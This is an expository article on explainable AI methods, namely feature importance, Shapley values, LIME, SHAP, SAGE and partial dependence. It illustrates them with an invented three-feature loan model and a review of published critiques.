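# Shared concepts across explainable AI methods: feature importance, interactions, partial dependence, counterfactuals, prototypes and knowledge infusion

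## What explanation methods are asked to explain

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI outputs understandable to people. Its first methods came from the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which reasoned with hand-written rules and could print the rules behind a conclusion. Interest revived around 2015, when learned models had spread into areas such as lending and medicine. A learned model may hold millions of numbers that no person chose, so printing them explains very little. Researchers call such a model a black box. Developers want explanations to find errors, regulators want them to check for unlawful treatment, and a refused loan applicant may want to know why they were refused.

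*GFGE* (Zhong, 2026) reports that some researchers treat interpretability as a precondition of explainability, others reverse the order, and many use the words interchangeably. It also points out that existing techniques draw on different evidence and answer different questions, which matters more than the terminology. Most of these techniques still start from the same object, a trained model treated as a function F that takes a list of features (input variables such as income, a pixel or a word) and returns a number.

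### Scores, decisions and a small loan model

A decision can depend on more than a model's estimate. A credit model may estimate how likely a person is to default, and the lender then weighs that estimate against costs and benefits and applies a threshold. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, point out that a lender may grant credit to somebody with a fairly high probability of default if the interest rate is high enough. An explanation of the estimate may therefore not explain why the lender refused a loan.

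An invented loan model, small enough to print in full, makes the difference concrete. It has three features, each equal to 0 or 1: I for a high income, H for a long credit history and D for a recent missed payment. The score is

F = 20 + 20I + 10H + 40IH − 20D

and the lender approves anyone who scores 50 or more. The term 40IH adds 40 points only when an applicant has both a high income and a long history. Suppose that the population consists of eight applicants, one for each combination of features. These eight also form the background, meaning the set of cases over which a method takes its averages.

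| High income (I) | Long history (H) | Missed payment (D) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | refused (applicant C) |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | refused |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 40 | refused |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 20 | refused (applicant A) |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 30 | refused |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 | refused |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 90 | approved |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 70 | approved |

The mean score is 35, and approval happens exactly when I = H = 1. A missed payment (D) lowers every score by 20 points but changes no decision, because 90 falls only to 70 and the other scores are below 50 either way. An explanation of the scores therefore has to mention D, while an explanation of the decisions can leave it out.

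Applicants A and C are both refused with the same score of 20, but they reach it differently. Every applicant starts with 20 points. A's high income adds 20 points and a missed payment subtracts 20. C has no high income, missed payment or long history, so C's score stays at 20.

A local explanation concerns one prediction, for instance why A scores 20. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over a whole population, for instance how much a high income tends to raise scores among the eight applicants. Explanations also differ in where they come from. A built-in explanation is part of how the model computes, as when somebody reads the loan formula and sees that a missed payment lowers the score by 20 points. A post hoc explanation comes after training, and many post hoc methods need only the model's outputs.

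The textbook chapter *Methods Overview* (Molnar, 2025) gives a common recipe for output-only methods: sample some data, alter feature values, collect the model's new predictions and aggregate them. With the loan model, an analyst could shuffle the D column among the eight applicants, run F again and average how far the scores move. The recipe explains much of the similarity among methods with different names, but it does not cover every method. A search for a counterfactual (a changed input, close to the original, for which the decision differs) also alters inputs and reruns the model, but it looks for one suitable case instead of taking an average. An analyst can choose prototypes, which are cases that represent many others well, from the data without running F.

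Molnar also warns that the line between built-in and post hoc explanations is blurry. Linear regression is the usual example of a readable model. Multiplying each feature value by its coefficient and subtracting the average of that product over the data gives the Shapley values, which most people class as a post hoc method.

### One mortgage task and ten customers

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches*, a survey by Islam, Eberle and colleagues (2021), describes XAI methods as sharing a small set of concepts. It lists feature importance, feature interactions, Shapley values, partial dependence, surrogate models (simple imitations of a complex model), counterfactuals, adversarial examples, prototypes and knowledge infusion. Earlier surveys had mostly described such methods one by one. Islam and colleagues demonstrated them on a single task, predicting whether a customer will default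 on a mortgage, using loan data from the American mortgage company Freddie Mac. The features included the customer's credit score, the unpaid balance, the interest rate and the number of days payments were late. Most of the demonstrations used the R package "iml", and several explained a random forest, a model that combines the outputs of many decision trees.

The global methods ranked the current unpaid balance first and the credit score last, both for importance and for strength of interaction with other features. A local method, the Shapley calculation, was consistent with this for one customer, whose predicted default value was 1.00 against an average of 0.53. It assigned 0.36 of the 0.47 difference to the current unpaid balance.

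For the methods that explain by example, the survey uses a table of ten customers sorted by increasing credit score. Most of the discussion is about four of these customers.

| Customer | Days late | Credit score | Defaulted | Use in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 162 | 680 | yes | prototype |
| 5 | 0 | 748 | yes | starting point of a counterfactual and of an adversarial example; criticism |
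| 6 | 0 | 749 | no | the changed case that customer 5 would match; criticism |
| 10 | 0 | 806 | no | prototype |

Customers 5 and 6 differ by one point of credit score, and the same pair serves three purposes, depending on who is asking and why. As a counterfactual, it shows that customer 5 would need a score of 749 to get a different prediction. As an adversarial example, meaning a small deliberate change of input that fools a model, it shows a lender how easily somebody could change the prediction. Both customers are also so close to the boundary that a model might put either of them in either class, so Islam and colleagues offer them as criticisms, the cases that prototypes such as customers 1 and 10 represent badly.

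The credit score ranks last in importance, even though changing it by a single point reverses one customer's outcome. Both findings can be true because importance summarises the model's behaviour over all customers, most of whom are far from the decision boundary, whereas the counterfactual concerns one customer close to it.

The ten-row illustration is slightly careless, though. Elsewhere in the survey, Islam and colleagues give a decision-tree rule that predicts default if the credit score is at most 748 *and* the payment is more than zero days late. Customer 5 is zero days late, so the rule already predicts no default, and an extra point of credit score would change nothing. The "Defaulted" column also shares its name with the variable that records what customers actually did. If the table lists actual outcomes rather than predictions, comparing customers 5 and 6 doesn't show what a model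 would predict for either of them, and a counterfactual about a model requires its predictions for both cases.

### Six concepts and their questions

If the same two rows can serve as three explanations, sorting methods by technique is not enough, and it makes sense to sort them by the question they answer. *Questioning the AI* (2020), a paper on human-computer interaction, took this approach and introduced a bank of more than 50 questions that users ask AI systems. The questions came from interviews with 20 designers about 16 applications and fall into nine categories, including "why", "why not", "how to be that" and "what if". *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (Liao and Varshney, 2021) then matched the categories to methods. The table below applies the same idea to the six concepts.

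| Concept | Question it answers | Output | Local or global |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | Which features does the model depend on most? | One number per feature, or a ranking | Global; the local version, attribution, divides up one prediction |
| Partial dependence | How does the average prediction move as one feature changes? | A curve | Global |
| Feature interactions | Which features have a joint effect beyond the sum of their separate effects? | A strength for each feature or group of features | Usually global |
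| Counterfactuals | What would have to be different for the decision to change? | An altered copy of the input | Local |
| Prototypes and criticisms | Which cases are typical, and which cases do the typical ones miss? | A few cases | Global for a dataset; local when a similar case supports one prediction |
| Knowledge infusion | What does the prediction mean in the terms of the field? | A prediction tied to rules or concepts that experts already use | Either |

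Some of these entries are matters of judgement. Islam and colleagues class prototypes as local, for example, while Molnar classes them as global. Liao and Varshney allow for both, since representative examples can give an overview of a model and a similar past case with the same outcome can justify a single prediction. They also list partial dependence twice, under "how" as a picture of the whole model and under "what if" for a user with one particular case in mind. An average curve fits the first use better. In the loan model, a high income raises the score by an average of 40 points over the eight applicants, but by 20 for those with a short history and 60 for those with a long one.

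Knowledge infusion supplies the terms used in an explanation, while the other five concepts are types of explanation. For example, a lender could compute feature importance either for raw features or for the categories that credit analysts traditionally use, such as a borrower's capital and collateral.

Many reasonable questions fall outside the table. A might ask whether the missed payment on file happened, or why the lender set the threshold at 50. No analysis of F can help answer either question. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* that most methods explain model outputs and neglect the data, the set-up of the analysis and the quality of the model. Their own bank of 112 questions covers those areas as well.

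### Explanations as statistics of a function

The table assumes that each concept comes with a definite question. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, argue that many explanation methods do not. They begin with a definition. A statistic of a dataset, such as the mean, turns a large object into one number or a few. A statistic of a function does the same for a model: it takes the function F, a probability distribution P over inputs and possibly a particular input x, and returns a short list of numbers,

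T(F, P, x) = (t₁, …, tₖ).

Shapley values and the closest input to x with a different label both fit this definition. It also covers quantities that aren't usually called explanations, such as a model's error rate on new data or a measure of its fairness. For the loan model, the mean score of 35 and the approval rate of one quarter are both statistics.

Bordt and colleagues count a statistic as an explanation only if it has an interpretation, meaning that it formalises some intuitive concept and the relation between the two is clear. Nobody can strictly prove that a formula captures an informal idea, but they describe two ways to argue that it does. One is to show that several independently proposed formulas are equivalent, as researchers did in the 1930s for definitions of what a machine can compute. The other is to list the properties that any adequate formula must have and show that only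 one formula has them all.

Counterfactuals answer a clear question, because "what would need to change to get a different prediction?" is practically their definition. It is less clear what question feature attributions answer. They are supposed to show which features were important for a prediction, but different attribution methods give very different results for the same prediction. Bordt and colleagues conclude that the methods cannot all be formalising the same concept.

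All eight scores in the loan model are visible, yet "how important is income?" still has no single answer, which suggests that opacity is not the source of the problem. The answer could be 20 points, 60 points, or an average of the two under some choice of weights. Each number correctly answers a more exact question, and the word "important" is too vague to determine which question is meant. A defender of Shapley values can reply that these values do have a derivation of the second type, from a list of fairness conditions that only one formula meets. This seems right, and it weakens the argument from disagreement between methods, but it doesn't settle whether those conditions are what a loan applicant or a regulator means by importance.

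Bordt and colleagues expect people to make errors with statistics that lack a clear interpretation, because they already make errors with statistics that have one. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true, but scientists regularly misread it as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. In XAI, some users have inferred that a feature with an attribution of zero is irrelevant, or that a model must be fair if it gives a protected characteristic an attribution of zero, but neither conclusion follows. Bordt and colleagues recommend stating which specific questions a method can answer instead of asking whether a model is "interpretable". Someone worried about fairness should compute one of the existing fairness measures instead of trying to infer fairness from a general-purpose explanation.

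An opposing tradition holds that algorithmic explanations should resemble the ones people give each other. Liao and Varshney hold that an explanation's effectiveness depends on the person receiving it, so no property of F or of a statistic can guarantee it. Bordt and colleagues think the resemblance between human and algorithmic explanations is superficial, and they expect most methods to be useful mainly to experts. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because both sides want to begin with questions that people actually have. A clear interpretation seems necessary for a useful explanation, but only studies of readers can show whether a given reader can use it.

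*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) raises a different objection. Its title refers to an experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The paper accepts the statistical view for questions about a system's observable behavior. But it argues that many claims in the field are about intervention, such as the claim that a certain component of a network carries out a certain step, and that these claims need a causal model of the system's parts. For example, one program could compute the loan score from the formula while another looked it up in the printed table. Every statistic of F would be the same for both programs, so those statistics could not show which one the lender runs. The paper recommends that researchers state which queries an explanation should answer, and check that their method does not produce explanations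 that look just as good for a network with random weights.

Even a well-posed question may have an answer that reveals very little. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) consider someone who knows only that a model belongs to some broad class of functions and has seen one prediction. Many functions in the class agree with that prediction. A local explanation rules some of them out, and they call it informative if the remaining functions form a less complex set, by a standard measure from learning theory. They prove that counterfactuals are not informative about differentiable functions in general, and that Shapley-based explanations are not informative about decision trees in general. Counterfactuals become informative if there is a limit on how steeply the function can change, and Shapley-based explanations become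 informative if the trees are shallow. Günther and colleagues therefore doubt that current local post hoc methods could satisfy Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, which provides for a right to an explanation.

The loan model roughly illustrates this point. Suppose A does not know the formula and learns that a long credit history would have brought approval. A then knows the decision for one other combination of features, I = H = D = 1. If the eight scores could be any numbers, A can infer nothing about the remaining combinations. If the lender also discloses that a missed payment never raises a score, A can infer that an applicant with a high income, a long history and no missed payment would be approved too.

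## Explaining by scoring features: feature importance and Shapley values

Feature scores reduce a model, or one of its predictions, to one number per feature. A reader can quickly read a short ranking and compare it across models or applicants, and a developer can notice a high score for a feature that shouldn't matter.

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) gave an early demonstration of how feature scores can help with debugging. They trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it classified 94% of the test posts correctly. They then scored the words behind individual predictions and found that "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers, were among the most important. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the classifier had learned a quirk of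 the dataset. On ordinary web pages about the two subjects, its accuracy was only 57.3%. A second classifier, trained without many of the suspicious words, did worse on the newsgroup test (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%). After reading short lists of scored words, crowd workers with no training in machine learning usually picked the second classifier as the better one, even though its test accuracy was lower.

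In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students. Ten students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After the students saw which image regions had most influenced the predictions, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The students judged the same pictures both times, so a second look may explain part of the change, though probably not most of it.

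### Permutation importance

Permutation importance measures how much worse a model predicts when one feature stops carrying information. Leo Breiman introduced it in 2001 for random forests. An analyst first computes the model's average error on cases with known outcomes, e_orig. The analyst then gives each case the feature value of another case, keeps its other features and its outcome, and computes the new error, e_switch. The feature keeps its overall distribution but loses its connection to the outcome. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define the model's reliance on the feature as

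MR = e_switch / e_orig

or, alternatively, as the difference between the two errors. A ratio of 2 means that the error doubles, and a ratio of 1 means that the model does not rely on the feature for its accuracy. Breiman shuffled the feature once and worked through the forest tree by tree. Fisher and colleagues average over all pairs of cases and treat the model as a whole, so their version works for any model.

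The loan table contains no outcomes, so we treat the scores as the truth. The original error is then zero, and only the difference makes sense. A random draw changes an applicant's income feature half of the time. When it does, the score moves by 20 points if the history is short and by 60 if it is long. The squared changes, 400 and 3,600, average 2,000, which we halve to 1,000 because income changes only half of the time. The same calculation gives 650 for history, where the score moves by 10 or 50 points, and 200 for a missed payment, where it always moves by 20.

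These numbers measure importance for the output, meaning how far the scores move. Importance for accuracy can be quite different. Suppose applicants' real creditworthiness followed the loan formula without its last term, so that missed payments made no difference. The model would wrongly subtract 20 points from half of the applicants, for a mean squared error of 200. If D were shuffled, the model would subtract the 20 points from a random half instead, and the error would still be 200. D would therefore have no importance for accuracy, even though a missed payment would still lower an applicant's score by 20 points. A lender deciding whether to keep buying payment records needs importance for accuracy, while an auditor checking how the model treats people with missed payments needs importance for the output.

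Shuffling a feature's values can even reduce a model's error. If a missed payment really raised creditworthiness by 20 points, the error would fall from 800 to 600 after the shuffle, a ratio of 0.75. Fisher and colleagues note that ratios below 1 can arise this way, when a model has the direction of a relationship wrong.

A permutation score also describes only one model, and another model may predict equally well from different features. Fisher and colleagues therefore look at every model in a chosen class whose error is close to that of a reference model, and report the lowest and highest reliance on a feature among them. They applied this method to COMPAS, a score for the risk of reoffending whose formula is proprietary. They examined the range of reliance among models that predicted COMPAS scores fairly well, and concluded that race, sex and their proxies were probably not the dominant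 factors in the score. This conclusion depends on the assumption that at least one well-performing model in their class relies on those features to the same degree as COMPAS.

### LIME

Permutation importance is global, whereas LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) scores features for a single prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on the newsgroup posts and the wolves. It is a surrogate method that fits a simple linear model g to approximate the complex model F near one case x.

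LIME first describes the case in parts that a person can recognise, such as the presence of each word in a text or of each patch in an image. It then creates variants by switching off random parts, runs F on each variant z, and weights the variants by their closeness to x:

π(z) = exp(−distance(x, z)² / σ²)

Finally, it looks for the linear model with the smallest weighted squared error,

Σ π(z) × (F(z) − g(z))²

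while using no more than a set number of parts. The coefficients of g are the scores. To test the method, Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to readable models that used at most ten features for any case, so that the right answer was known. LIME recovered more than 90% of those features on average.

The width σ determines which variants count as close, so it can change the ranking of the features. Applicant A has a high income, a short history and a missed payment, and the variants are all eight combinations of the three features. If each feature that differs from A's divides a variant's weight by four, the fitted slopes are 28 for income, 42 for history and −20 for a missed payment. If all eight variants have equal weight, the slopes are 40, 30 and −20. The narrower fit ranks history first because a long history would add 50 points to A's score. The wider fit ranks income first because it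 gives more weight to variants with long histories, for which a high income adds 60 points.

### The Shapley value

The Shapley value needs no definition of closeness. Lloyd Shapley devised it in the early 1950s to divide the payoff of a cooperative game among the players. It starts from a value function v(S), which gives the payoff that any coalition S of players could obtain. When the method explains a prediction, the features are the players. A common choice for v(S) is the average output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the remaining features vary as they do in the background. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

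φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i. The first bracket is the share of orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. The formula therefore averages the contribution of i over every order in which an analyst could reveal the features.

For applicant A and the income feature, the six orderings are:

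| Order of revealing features | Average score before income | Average score after income | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, H, D | 35 | 55 | +20 |
| I, D, H | 35 | 55 | +20 |
| D, I, H | 25 | 45 | +20 |
| H, I, D | 20 | 30 | +10 |
| H, D, I | 10 | 20 | +10 |
| D, H, I | 10 | 20 | +10 |

The mean is +15. High income adds less to the score once the short history is known, because A can no longer get the 40-point bonus. The same procedure gives −20 for the short history and −10 for the missed payment. The three values sum to −15, the difference between A's score of 20 and the mean score of 35. Applicant C also scores 20, but C's values are −15 for income, −10 for history and +10 for having no missed payment.

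Shapley proved that only this formula satisfies four axioms, which Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, state as follows:

- Efficiency: the values sum to the payoff of all players minus the payoff of none.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition receive the same value.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition receives zero.
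- Linearity: if a game is a weighted sum of two other games, its values are the same weighted sum of their values.

### SHAP, integrated gradients and SAGE

According to *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026), the Shapley value has become the de facto standard for explaining complex models. Much of this is due to SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a tool introduced by Lundberg and Lee (2017) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They observed that LIME and five other methods all express a prediction as a constant plus one term per feature. They then argued that only Shapley values satisfy three properties: the constant and terms sum to the prediction (local accuracy), absent features receive zero (missingness), and a feature's term never falls when the model changes so that the feature's contributions all stay the same or grow (consistency). LIME can violate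 local accuracy, as when the narrower fit above predicts 21.6 for A instead of 20.

Lundberg and Lee also found weights with which a regression like LIME's returns exact Shapley values. For a coalition of s features out of M, the weight is

π = (M − 1) / [ C(M, s) × s × (M − s) ]

where C(M, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. The empty and full coalitions have infinite weight, which forces the fit to match both the average output and the actual prediction. With three features, the other six coalitions each have a weight of 1/3. This method, Kernel SHAP, estimates all of a prediction's values in one regression.

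The 2017 uniqueness theorem mistakenly omits symmetry, a condition of the 1985 result by the game theorist H. Peyton Young on which it builds. Lundberg and Lee believed that consistency made symmetry redundant, but van Batenburg (2025) gives a counterexample in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*. The loan model provides another. An analyst who always reveals income first, history second and the missed payment last gets +20, −25 and −10 for A. This rule has all three properties but does not produce Shapley values. Van Batenburg also proves that the theorem holds once symmetry is restored, so the mistake does not change the values that SHAP tries to compute.

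For neural networks, integrated gradients is a common alternative, introduced in 2017 by Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues. It moves the input in a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x and accumulates the slope of the output along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

The values sum to the difference between the outputs for x and x′. If the loan formula also accepted values between 0 and 1, and applicant C were the baseline, the values for A would be +20 for income, 0 for history and −20 for the missed payment. The value for history would be 0 because A and C both have a short history.

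SHAP values are local, but analysts often average their absolute values or squares over many cases to get a global ranking. SAGE, which Ian Covert and colleagues introduced in 2020, instead applies the Shapley formula to the model's performance. As Whitehouse and colleagues define it, v(S) is the best performance possible with only the features in S. If we again treat the loan model's score as the truth, the mean squared error is 825 with no features and 0 with all three. SAGE divides this reduction of 825 among the features.

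| Global measure | Income | History | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 1,000 | 650 | 200 |
| Mean absolute SHAP | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| Mean squared SHAP | 425 | 250 | 100 |
| SAGE | 450 | 275 | 100 |

All four measures produce the same ranking, but income is five times as important as a missed payment by the first measure and twice as important by the second. A reader who uses the sizes, and not just the ranking, therefore needs to know which measure produced them.

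### What the axioms leave open

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, accept the mathematics but question whether people can use the numbers it produces. The axioms specify how to divide the payoff from any value function, but the analyst has to choose that function. If the analyst explains A's decision (1 for approval, 0 for refusal) instead of A's score, the values become +1/8 for income, −3/8 for history and 0 for the missed payment. The values for the decision and the values for the score both satisfy all four axioms.

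Kumar and colleagues also question additivity, the part of linearity that concerns sums of games, because it is unclear why someone with one prediction to explain should care about the sum of two games. Additivity has a large effect on the result. Without it, an analyst could give zero to features that never contribute and divide the total equally among the rest, which would assign −5 to each of A's features, including the high income. Young's theorem offers a reasonable defense of the formula, since it gives the same result with consistency in place of additivity, and consistency is easier to defend as a requirement on explanations.

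Other objections to Shapley values concern their interpretation. When a model multiplies independent features that each average zero, Shapley values give each feature an equal share of the output, even if one feature is 10 and the other is 0.1. This doesn't help someone see which feature was unusual, although the equal split is defensible because no feature has any effect when another is at its average.

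A positive Shapley value does not imply that increasing the feature would raise the output, either. Kumar and colleagues give the model f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The average output is 0. A person with x = 1 gets an output of 2, so the Shapley value of x is +2. But 2 is the model's maximum output, and any increase in x would lower it.

Shapley values explain why an output differs from the average, which Kumar and colleagues point out may be an odd comparison. No applicant in the loan table has the average score of 35, and A is more likely to ask about the threshold of 50. Kumar and colleagues also cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP output represents but still used it to judge whether a model was ready for deployment.

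These objections matter less for debugging than for explaining a decision to the person it affects. If the word "Posting" appears near the top of a list, that is a reason to inspect the data, whatever its exact score means. Kumar and colleagues themselves acknowledge that Shapley-based methods might inform an investigation, even if they do not directly answer the questions being investigated.

### Irrelevant features with high scores

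Other critics compare Shapley values with a logical definition of relevance. They call a set of features sufficient if fixing those features at their current values guarantees the prediction. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set from which no feature can be removed without making the set insufficient. A's short history guarantees refusal on its own, so history is relevant, while income and the missed payment are irrelevant. Yet income has a Shapley value of +1/8 for that decision.

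Larger conflicts are possible. Huang and Marques-Silva, in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), counted cases in which an irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) presents a decision tree with four features in which the only irrelevant feature has the largest absolute Shapley value. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, give a case small enough to check by hand:

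| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 (the case to explain) |

Feature 1 alone guarantees the output of 1, so feature 2 makes no difference once feature 1 is known. But feature 1 has a Shapley value of 0 and feature 2 has a value of 1/4. The average output is 3/4. Revealing feature 1 first raises it by 1/4, to 1. Revealing feature 2 first raises it to 5/4, and revealing feature 1 then lowers it by 1/4. The Shapley value averages a feature's contributions over both orders, so those of feature 1 cancel. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) extends the result to continuous models, so it does not depend on yes-or-no features.

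An obvious defence of Shapley values is that they measure something different from logical relevance. A Shapley value describes how the expected output changes as features become known, and A's high income raises the expected chance of approval from 1/4 to 1/2 before the history is known. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) responds that any interpretation of the values would mislead people if a decisive feature can receive zero. It adds that the examples disprove interpretations that proponents of Shapley values had published.

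The formula computes what its defenders say it does, but people misread the result, as the critics argue. A score of zero can mean either that a feature never mattered or that its positive and negative contributions cancelled, and readers cannot tell which from the score alone. Létoffé and colleagues go further and call for researchers to reassess the main conclusions of the many publications that rely on SHAP. That seems warranted for publications that treat a low score as proof that a feature had no influence, but less so for those that use the scores to summarise average changes in output.

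The critics blame the value function, not the Shapley formula, and have proposed several replacements. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) bases v on whether outputs are similar to the prediction being explained, but acknowledges that the new scores can still mislead for yes-or-no classifiers. For these classifiers, "same as A's decision" only relabels the decision. Marques-Silva and colleagues instead set v(S) to 1 if S is sufficient and to 0 otherwise, so irrelevant features always receive 0. For A's refusal, history receives 1 and the other features 0. For C, whose low income and short history are each sufficient for refusal, income and history receive 1/2 each. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva, 2025) argues that this wastes information from insufficient sets, and adds two scores that measure how well a feature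 excludes adversarial examples.

Létoffé and colleagues compared SHAP with nuSHAP, a tool that uses the sufficiency-based value function. They measured how far the two tools' top-ranked features overlapped, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical rankings. The average was 0.84 on the small iris dataset, below 0.2 on the 166-feature dataset clean1, and 0.0 on images of handwritten digits. Since the two tools aim at different quantities, the low figures show that the choice of value function matters in practice, but not that SHAP computed its own quantity badly. For complex models, nuSHAP checks sufficiency only against a sample of cases, so a set of features can pass the check even though some input outside the sample would change the prediction.

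### Computing cost and sampling error

An exact Shapley calculation evaluates v for every coalition, which takes 8 evaluations for the loan model and about a million for a model with 20 features. Each evaluation may be an average over many cases. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) puts the practical limit at about 20 features. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the problem is NP-hard in general, so nobody expects an efficient method that works for every model.

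Some types of model allow shortcuts for computing Shapley values. For a linear model, the calculation needs only the coefficients and the feature means. TreeSHAP computes the values efficiently for decision trees and their ensembles, and *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) lists similar exact methods for Gaussian processes, graph neural networks and several other types. For neural networks more generally, *Verified SHAP* (2026) computes bounds that provably contain the exact values.

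Without such a shortcut, analysts estimate Shapley values, most simply by drawing random orderings and averaging the feature's contributions. For A's income, half of the orderings give 10 and half give 20, so the standard error after r draws is 5/√r, or half a point after 100 draws. nuSHAP uses a sampling algorithm of this kind, and the user sets a maximum error and the probability of exceeding it.

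Another approach uses the multilinear extension of a game. It includes each other player with probability q, then averages the player's expected contribution over q from 0 to 1. The expected contribution of A's income is 20 − 10q, which again averages 15. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) develops this approach and reports exact values for comparison only on datasets with few features. FastSHAP, as *OperatorSHAP* (2026) describes it, trains a separate network to return all the values for a new case in one pass. This is worthwhile when there are many cases to explain, but the separate network's errors carry over into the explanations.

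*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) showed that LIME also has sampling error, because each run fits its line to a new random set of variants. More computing reduces this kind of error, but it cannot remove the error that comes from training the model on a limited dataset. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020) complained that many methods, including permutation importance and Shapley values, gave no estimate of uncertainty, and they compared the risk with the misuse of p-values.

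Confidence intervals have since become an active research topic. *φ-Table* (2025) fits a linear regression to a model's outputs, using the features that SHAP ranks highest, and reports standard errors and p-values for the coefficients. These measure uncertainty in the regression coefficients, not in the SHAP values.

Whitehouse and colleagues construct confidence intervals for mean absolute and mean squared SHAP. The intervals concern the relationship between features and outcomes in the population, which the analyst must estimate with a model. Inserting the fitted model directly into the SHAP formula produces a bias, and the intervals would then be valid only if the model's error shrank faster with sample size than a flexible model's can. They add correction terms that cancel the leading part of this bias. For mean absolute SHAP, because the absolute value function has a corner at zero,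 they also replace it with a smooth curve that approaches it as the sample grows.

Their intervals cover the version of SHAP in which the unknown features vary independently of the known ones, which is what the most common software computes. Other versions account for the correlations between features. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), the packages shapr and xplainfi can both estimate Shapley importance for these versions, but neither supplies intervals with established coverage guarantees.

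## Explaining by drawing the effect of a feature: partial dependence

A feature score cannot show the shape of an effect. In the example from Kumar and colleagues, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², the Shapley value at x = 1 does not show that the output peaks there, but a plot of the output against x does.

Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, introduced a plot of this kind for models with many features. In one of his examples, a model trained on 9,409 questionnaires from shopping-mall customers in the San Francisco Bay Area predicted income from 13 other answers. The curve for age rose to a peak at 45–54 and then fell, a shape that an importance ranking would not show. Curves can also show thresholds. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, plotted predicted house prices in 506 areas around Boston against air pollution. Predicted prices hardly changed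 until the concentration of nitrogen oxides reached about 0.67 parts per 10 million, and then they dropped.

An analyst can turn a curve into a score but can't recover the curve from it. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) computes such a score from a related type of curve.

### Setting one feature for everyone

The partial dependence of a model F on feature j is the average prediction when everyone has the same value v for that feature and keeps their own values for the others:

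PDⱼ(v) = E[ F(v, X₋ⱼ) ]

Here X₋ⱼ stands for all features except j, and the average runs over their distribution in the population. With n cases, the estimate is

PDⱼ(v) ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ F(v, xᵢ,₋ⱼ)

To draw the curve for age, an analyst sets everyone's age to 20, runs the model on all cases and averages the predictions. The analyst repeats this for 30, 40 and so on, and joins the points. With n cases, a curve with k points takes k × n runs of the model. Tree-based models allow shortcuts, and *Woodelf++* (2026) presents a fast algorithm for ensembles of trees.

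For income in the loan model, the calculation looks like this. Each of the first four rows covers two applicants.

| Other features | Score with low income | Score with high income | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short history, no missed payment | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Short history, missed payment | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Long history, no missed payment | 30 | 90 | 60 |
| Long history, missed payment | 10 | 70 | 60 |
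| Average (partial dependence) | 15 | 55 | 40 |

The curve rises by 40 points, but no applicant's score rises by that amount. Friedman knew of this problem and recommended the average only when a feature's effect does not depend too strongly on the other features. If the model is the sum of one part that uses only feature j and another that uses only the other features, the curve describes the effect of j completely. The missed payment in the loan model meets this condition. Its curve falls from 45 to 25, and every applicant's score falls by the same 20 points.

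### Individual curves

Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, proposed drawing a separate line for each case, which they called an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve:

ICEᵢ(v) = F(v, xᵢ,₋ⱼ)

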